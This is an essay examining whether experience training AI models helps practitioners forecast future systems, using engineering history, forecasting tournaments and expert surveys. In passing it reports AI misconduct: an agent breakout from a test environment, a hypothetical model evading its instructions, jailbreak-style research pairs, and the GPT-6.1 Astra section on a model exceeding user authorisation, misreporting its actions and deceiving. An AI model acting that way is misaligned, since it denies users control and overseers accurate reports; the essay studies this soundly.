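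With agents, the largest change is in how people use the model. Someone who has tested many single answers has seen how a model responds to a question, but not how it behaves after thousands of its own actions have shaped the situation. The breakout of agents from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 was a failure of this kind, and experience with single answers had not been enough to prevent it.

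AI systems that do AI research would change the designer as well as the design. Practitioners are well placed to judge how useful such systems are because they use them. Jackson cites Fred Brooks's remark that open-source software succeeds partly because its builders also use it and so know what they need. But a researcher's sense of how long a project takes comes from working with people. If models did most of the work, that experience might be a poor guide to the pace of progress, even if every model still had a familiar design.

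### One tradition or several breaks

On one reading, all four advances belong to a single tradition. Developers still build a large network, choose a number that measures its performance, and adjust the parameters step by step to improve that number. A practitioner from 2020 would recognise most of what they use. If so, her knowledge should carry over fairly well, although she would still have to watch for neglected effects.

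On the other reading, the tradition has broken several times, because an operational principle explains how a device achieves its *purpose*, and the purpose of language models has changed. A language model in 2020 continued text plausibly, and it could do so because it had learned from a great deal of text. That does not explain why an agent keeps working on a faulty program until it runs. Two people can therefore agree about every detail of the network and still disagree about whether the design is new, because one is looking at the configuration and the other at the purpose.

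Practitioners know how the training program changes the parameters, but usually not how the finished network multiplies two numbers or what makes it stop before finishing a task. Both readings nevertheless assume that they know how their models work, as Vincenti's normal designers knew how their devices worked. A designer of piston engines could trace the force from the burning fuel to the propeller. Training another language model is normal design because the developers have a proven configuration and good reason to expect success. But they lack the full understanding that usually came with normal design in aviation, so they have less knowledge to rely on when they leave familiar conditions.

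LeCun expects a much deeper break. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported, in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, that he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He favours systems that learn to predict how the world changes, partly from video. If he is right, experience with language models may help in forecasting human-level AI about as little as experience with piston engines helped in forecasting jets.

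LeCun has offered something like a presumptive anomaly in support. In talks in 2023, he argued that if a model goes wrong with probability e at each token, the probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model makes one error per thousand tokens, a 5,000-token answer would be correct only about 0.7% of the time. The calculation is sound if errors are independent and a model can never recover from one. But DeepSeek's researchers saw their model stop and rework earlier steps, and agents now complete tasks that take far more than 5,000 tokens. This argument therefore fails, much as Buckingham's figure for slow aircraft did not establish how jets would perform at high speed. LeCun's other arguments, such as his claim that text contains too little information about the physical world, do not depend on this formula.

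### Engineering and philosophy

In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt contrasted two ways of thinking about future systems. People who take what he calls the engineering approach start from existing models and look for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. People who take the philosophical approach start from very advanced systems and use thought experiments. In a well-known example from Nick Bostrom, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them.

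Steinhardt works mostly in the first way but thinks that machine-learning researchers undervalue the second. He argues that an increase in quantity can produce a new kind of behaviour. For example, GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its instructions, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. Someone extrapolating from earlier models might not have thought to measure this ability.

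He also argues that experimental findings often carry over surprisingly far. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny, deliberate changes to a picture could make a network misidentify it, and much larger networks have had the same weakness. He therefore wants researchers to use thought experiments to notice possible problems and experiments to learn how real systems behave.

The bridge disasters support this advice. Someone who asked what wind might do to a very light roadway could have tested a model. But the turbojet fits neither approach neatly. Whittle reasoned about a machine that nobody had built, as Steinhardt's philosophers do, but he used equations that others had tested, so he could estimate the speeds at which it would be worth having. Bostrom's thought experiment draws attention to a danger but provides no estimate of when to expect it or how likely it is. AI researchers have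 few theories that could provide such figures for a new kind of system.

### What is left of the distinction

Vincenti admitted that normal design is hard to tell from radical design at middle levels of novelty. Jackson goes further and says that no design is radical in every respect. For example, Karl Benz had already built successful petrol engines when he designed his first car in the 1880s. His engine was fairly mature, but the car had only one front wheel, probably because he could not work out how to steer two. Some seventy years earlier, a carriage builder had patented a solution that would have carried over to the car, but Benz did not know about it.

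Whether a design counts as normal also depends on which part of the project one looks at. According to Pitt, Vincenti divided normal design into levels, from defining the project and laying out the whole aircraft down to details such as the shape of a wing's cross-section. An AI agent can be normal at every lower level, with a familiar network, optimizer and data, and still be new at the top because people have given it a new job. An engineer who works on the optimizer might then honestly report that nothing fundamental has changed.

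Sometimes nobody can tell until later whether a design is normal or radical. In *The Technical Shaping of Technology*, Vincenti (1995) reconstructs the reasoning behind Thomas Edison's electric lighting. Thick copper wires were expensive, and thin ones wasted too much power unless the current was small, so Edison needed lamps with a high resistance. Vincenti maintains that this logic shaped the outcome from the start, but concedes that Edison and his colleagues could not know it when they began. Similarly, the transformer could reasonably have passed for an improvement in normal design when researchers introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation.

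A forecaster who waits to learn whether a design is normal or radical will therefore often wait too long, but she can still use the distinction to examine her premises one at a time. If the engineer expects the next model to train smoothly, she relies on premises about the network and the equipment, which will probably change little. If she expects it to run a business safely, she also needs premises about how it will be used, and she may have learned nothing about that from her training runs.

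Judging by the bridges, she should also ask which effects have been too small to notice so far. Suppose a model tries to get round its instructions once in every 100,000 actions. A team that tested 1,000 actions would have about a 99% chance of never seeing it happen. Customers whose agents took ten million actions a day would see it about a hundred times a day, even though nobody had changed the model.

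## How well machine-learning practitioners have forecast

If skill at training models gives people knowledge of later systems, people with that skill should forecast more accurately than equally informed people without it. Researchers have collected thousands of forecasts about AI since 2016, and some can now be checked against what happened.

### Choosing between two research ideas

Practitioners regularly have to forecast which of several ideas will work best when they decide what to try. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested how well researchers make such forecasts. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and wrote summaries that left out the results. Forecasters then predicted which idea had scored better on more of the paper's benchmarks,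 or standard tests.

The comparison with people used 45 pairs on five topics in language processing, with five researchers recruited for each topic. About two thirds of the 25 had published on their topic, and the rest had read widely. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair.

| Forecaster | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five experts | 22 of 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 of 45 | 60.0% |
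| Language model trained on earlier results | 29 of 45 | 64.4% |

The experts' majority vote did no better than chance. The 60% doesn't show skill either, because the researchers picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores. If five people judged nine pairs by tossing coins, the best of them would get about 69% right on average. The experts also disagreed a good deal. Each expert's verdict matched the majority's 75% of the time, but five coin-tossers would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it.

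With only 45 pairs, the true accuracy of such a majority could plausibly be between 35% and 63%, so the experts may have had some skill that the test was too small to detect. The model's seven-pair lead is also uncertain, but its 77% score on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much better evidence that it could do the task.

That model was a version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a program that searched older papers. Without the training, GPT-4.1 got about 52% right, even when it could search the papers. The improvement came from practice with thousands of known outcomes, which fits what psychologists have found about intuition and feedback. The model had never run experiments, so whatever it learned about which ideas succeed was already in published results, although a human reader might need several lifetimes to learn it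 from them.

The study provides less evidence about someone like the engineer. The experts had written between 2 and 90 papers each, and Wen and colleagues did not select them for skill at training large models. The experts judged summaries of other people's ideas, whereas the engineer chooses among ideas for a model she knows well and can run a small trial first. The ideas came from published papers, so the experts had little chance to show that they could reject hopeless ones. The study also had no group of human non-experts for comparison.

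*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a larger set of 11,488 pairs for training small models on the same task. Its premise is that researchers "routinely form useful intuitions from patterns across prior work". The 25 experts' results do not support this premise, though it may still be true.

### A tournament from 2022

Forecasts about the next generation of models have a longer record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or disease, and the others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in general. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. On four questions about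 AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

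A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For the olympiad, the experts' figure gives a score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95. Over all four questions the averages are 0.58 and 0.82. The experts were clearly closer, but someone who had answered "50%" every time would have scored 0.25.

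The four questions were all about progress in the same field, so they were not independent tests, and an event with a probability of 8.6% does sometimes happen. Still, the experts assigned an average probability of only 24.6% to what AI achieved, so most of them expected slower progress than their own field made.

The AI experts may have beaten the superforecasters because they knew more about AI, or because experts tend to expect fast progress in their own subject. Forecasts about climate technology give some support to the second explanation. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Both groups were too optimistic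 on both questions, and the experts more so. These experts were mostly different people from the AI experts, so their errors don't show that optimism alone produced the AI experts' lead, but they do make that lead weaker evidence of special insight.

Across all the settled questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But neither individual forecasters nor the median of everyone's forecasts beat a simple program that assumed current trends would continue, though the median was far more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events, which suit such a program. To show real insight, a forecaster would have had to predict when a trend was about to speed up or break, and few did so on the AI questions.

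The institute's account does not separate people who train models from other AI experts, so the tournament tests expertise in a broad sense.

### The institute's expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks its members for new forecasts every month. Late that year the institute asked members how well the best model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

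The experts' error was large, though perhaps smaller than it looks. A reader of the post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. At the time of the survey, the best models had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three.

Another question concerned METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's model Mythos. All three groups seem to have been too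 cautious, and expertise made almost no difference to their answers.

Many of the experts on LEAP's panel do not build AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. At most 43% could be practitioners, and the true share is probably much lower, since many computer scientists never train large models and many people in industry only sell or use them. The panel's median forecast is therefore weak evidence of what engineers in particular can foresee.

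The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that these four groups did not differ systematically in their beliefs. Groups with nearly the same forecasts must also have nearly the same accuracy. So if hands-on work greatly improves forecasting, it does so only for a subgroup too small to change the average forecast of the computer scientists or the people from industry.

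The leaders of the main AI companies were an exception, since they expected much more progress than the median expert. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

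We would see this ranking if skill at building AI gave people foresight. We would also see it if the leaders had looked at unreleased models, or if they always expected fast progress and happened to be judged during a fast period. The climate experts had the same optimism and did badly. A fair test of the leaders would include a period when AI progress slowed, and there hasn't been one since they became prominent.

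Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the panel, also graded his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. He attributes his early mistakes to placing his forecasts halfway between the trend before 2024 and the faster one since, and to not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected these errors. His self-assessment should be treated with some caution, but he made both corrections by thinking about curves, without needing to train a model.

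Another accurate forecast, *AI 2027*, came from outside the laboratories. This detailed scenario, published in 2025, was among the boldest predictions of its time. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the quantities in their scenario had changed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At those rates, progress they expected to take a year would take 16 to 18 months. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Kokotajlo had once worked at OpenAI, so he was not a typical outsider, but he and Lifland made their forecasts largely by studying trends.

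### Dates for machines that can do everything

AI Impacts, a research group, has run four surveys asking when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The survey by Grace and colleagues was the third. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that year's questions were almost identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers all four surveys, including one from December 2024 that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

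| Survey | Year by which researchers saw a 50% chance | Distance from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years |

Nobody can score these forecasts yet, because no such machine exists and none of the dates has passed. Suppose one researcher gives the machine a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and another gives it 10%. If it arrives in 2034, that is some evidence that the first researcher understood the matter better, because she gave arrival by 2035 three times the probability. But it is only one event, and she may have been lucky.

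If the researchers of 2022 had known that they would soon name a year 12 years earlier, they should have named it at once. They evidently did not foresee what happened in between, including the release of ChatGPT. Work from their own field surprised them, much as it did the tournament's experts. We can't infer from this that 2042 is still too late, since the researchers may have overreacted.

The AI researchers in these surveys are closer to practice than most of the institute's panel, but only about 10% of those invited in 2024 replied. AI Impacts also thinks its sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less. The surveys may therefore be missing the views of the people with the most experience of very large training runs.

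The wording of a survey question can affect forecasts more than the year of the survey. In 2024 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* by 2042, but they gave the same chance of automating every *occupation* by 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do any job. The 56-year gap is almost three times the 19 years by which the first date has moved since 2016. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers do not know why the gap is so large, but at least one of the two dates can't be a reliable guide to what researchers as a group expect. A survey by another team in 2019 changed the definition, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing much of the 2019 data with the other surveys.

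Conditions in a question can also disappear from the headline. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that outperforms a very good professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and, *if* that happened, named 2050 as the middle date. Taken together, the two answers imply a chance of about

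0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

by 2050, although "experts expect AGI by 2050" sounds like more. This AGI would not have to do physical work, so it should be easier to build than AI Impacts' machine, yet the panel's date is eight years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that prediction markets, and models based on growth in computing power, put their central estimates in the 2030s. Each method covers different people or assumptions, and none has a record with this kind of event.

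Forecasters may also misjudge how far away a result is. In the 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd himself gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed it, and doing so may take years. If the solution is correct, researchers treated a result that was one or two generations of models away as if it needed a new kind of system.

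Some evidence suggests that people inside the laboratories expect faster change. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that those in universities were more sceptical that AI doing AI research would lead to explosive growth. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasting experts on AI gave a median 20% chance that six years of progress would soon happen in two, while superforecasters gave 8%. Laboratory researchers may be drawing on their skill, but people who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join a laboratory. Events have not yet shown which side is right.

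We also can't identify the best long-range forecasters by their accuracy on short-range questions. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risks of the coming century, so the most accurate forecasters did not share a view that others could adopt.

### Famous hits and misses

In public debate, people judge practitioners mostly by a few well-known predictions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives his forecast a deadline of 2021 and marks it as missed. Hinton knew a great deal about how networks learn to recognise images, but that experience had taught him little about the rest of a radiologist's work, or about patients, costs and the law, which also affect whether hospitals still need radiologists.

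Amodei forecast in 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code, which the website also marks as missed. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its own models were writing more than 80% of the code it adopted. So he was wrong mainly about the timing at his own company, where he knew the tools and could encourage people to use them. He was much further off if he meant programmers everywhere.

The best-known successful forecast is that larger networks, trained with more data and computation, would keep improving. Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who both worked at OpenAI, often get credit for seeing this before most of their colleagues. Their forecast was partly a plan, since they helped build the models that confirmed it. But deciding to build those models did not guarantee that they would be capable, and the forecast would have been wrong if larger networks had stopped improving. This is probably the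 best evidence from individual forecasters that skill at building models yields knowledge of future ones.

The successful bets of Sutskever and Amodei are hard to assess as evidence of forecasting skill because we hear mostly about the winners. Equally skilled researchers bet on other methods, and few people now recall their predictions. To judge Sutskever and Amodei fairly, we would need a list of everyone's bets from the time, including the pair's own failed ones.

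Lists of failed forecasts are also selective. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and found only one correct, that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad. But by its own description it collects "the loudest public predictions", and cautious forecasts seldom get much attention. Its score of one in five therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of the less publicized forecasts that engineers make at work.

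Company targets should be listed separately from forecasts. OpenAI set out to build an automated "research intern" and announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had done so. The company chose the goal, put people and computers to work on it, defined success and judged the result. Reaching the target is good evidence that OpenAI can carry out such a plan, and choosing an achievable goal may have taken sound judgment. But because OpenAI could help bring the result about, its target should not count as a correct prediction in the way an outsider's forecast of the same event would.

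### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because of what it had found in its own tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also behaved deceptively more often than the previous model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

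The failed safety test does not show that the trainers had not foreseen how their model would behave. Their plan to release it within weeks suggests they were not sure it would fail, but a plan that includes a safety test allows for failure. If they had thought the model had a 70% chance of passing, it would have been sensible to prepare for an October release, and this one failure would not show that 70% was wrong.

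Some people at OpenAI probably expected trouble with models acting without permission, since the company's tests covered staying within scope. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI faced a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from acting without permission. An engineer who understood this trade-off could have predicted that less laziness would bring more unauthorised actions. But predicting whether the increase would be small enough to accept required knowing its size, which OpenAI seems to have learned only by testing the finished model.

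The case shows that the trainers could not reliably produce the behaviour they wanted at the first attempt, even with a model that followed closely on an earlier one, but that they could detect the problem before the model's public release. The most useful evidence of whether they foresaw the problem would be probabilities they wrote down before the tests, but OpenAI has not published any. Without them, any claim that the trainers were surprised, or that they expected the problem, is a guess.

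### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies adequately tests the builder's inference. Wen and colleagues had no human non-experts, the tournament did not separate practitioners from other experts, and the surveys cover events that have not happened. A good test would put the same questions, at the same time, to people who have recently trained large models and to people who have not but know the same facts, and then score both groups.

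Equal information for practitioners and outsiders is the hardest condition to meet, because practitioners see results inside their own company. A test could instead ask practitioners to forecast a rival company's next model. They would have no private results for that model and no influence over it, so if they scored better than well-read outsiders, it would be hard to attribute the difference to access or control. The outsiders would need a similar reading list and some practice at giving probabilities, so that the test did not simply reward experience with probabilities.

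The groups might still differ in talent. Someone who forecasts well may have done so before she trained any models, and a laboratory may have hired her for that reason. To account for this, researchers could follow people who move into training jobs from other work at the same company. They could compare these people's forecasts before and after the move with those of colleagues who stayed. If skill at training models improves forecasting, the scores of those who moved should improve more.

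Such a study would need many questions. If the difference between the two groups' Brier scores varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.15, the researchers would need about 70 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 440 to detect an advantage of 0.02. Questions about the same model are not independent, so the study would have to cover many models from several companies. This is feasible for forecasts of the next training run and, over a few years, for forecasts of the next generation of models. The study should also include the simple program that extends current trends, because practitioners could forecast better than the outsiders but worse than the program.
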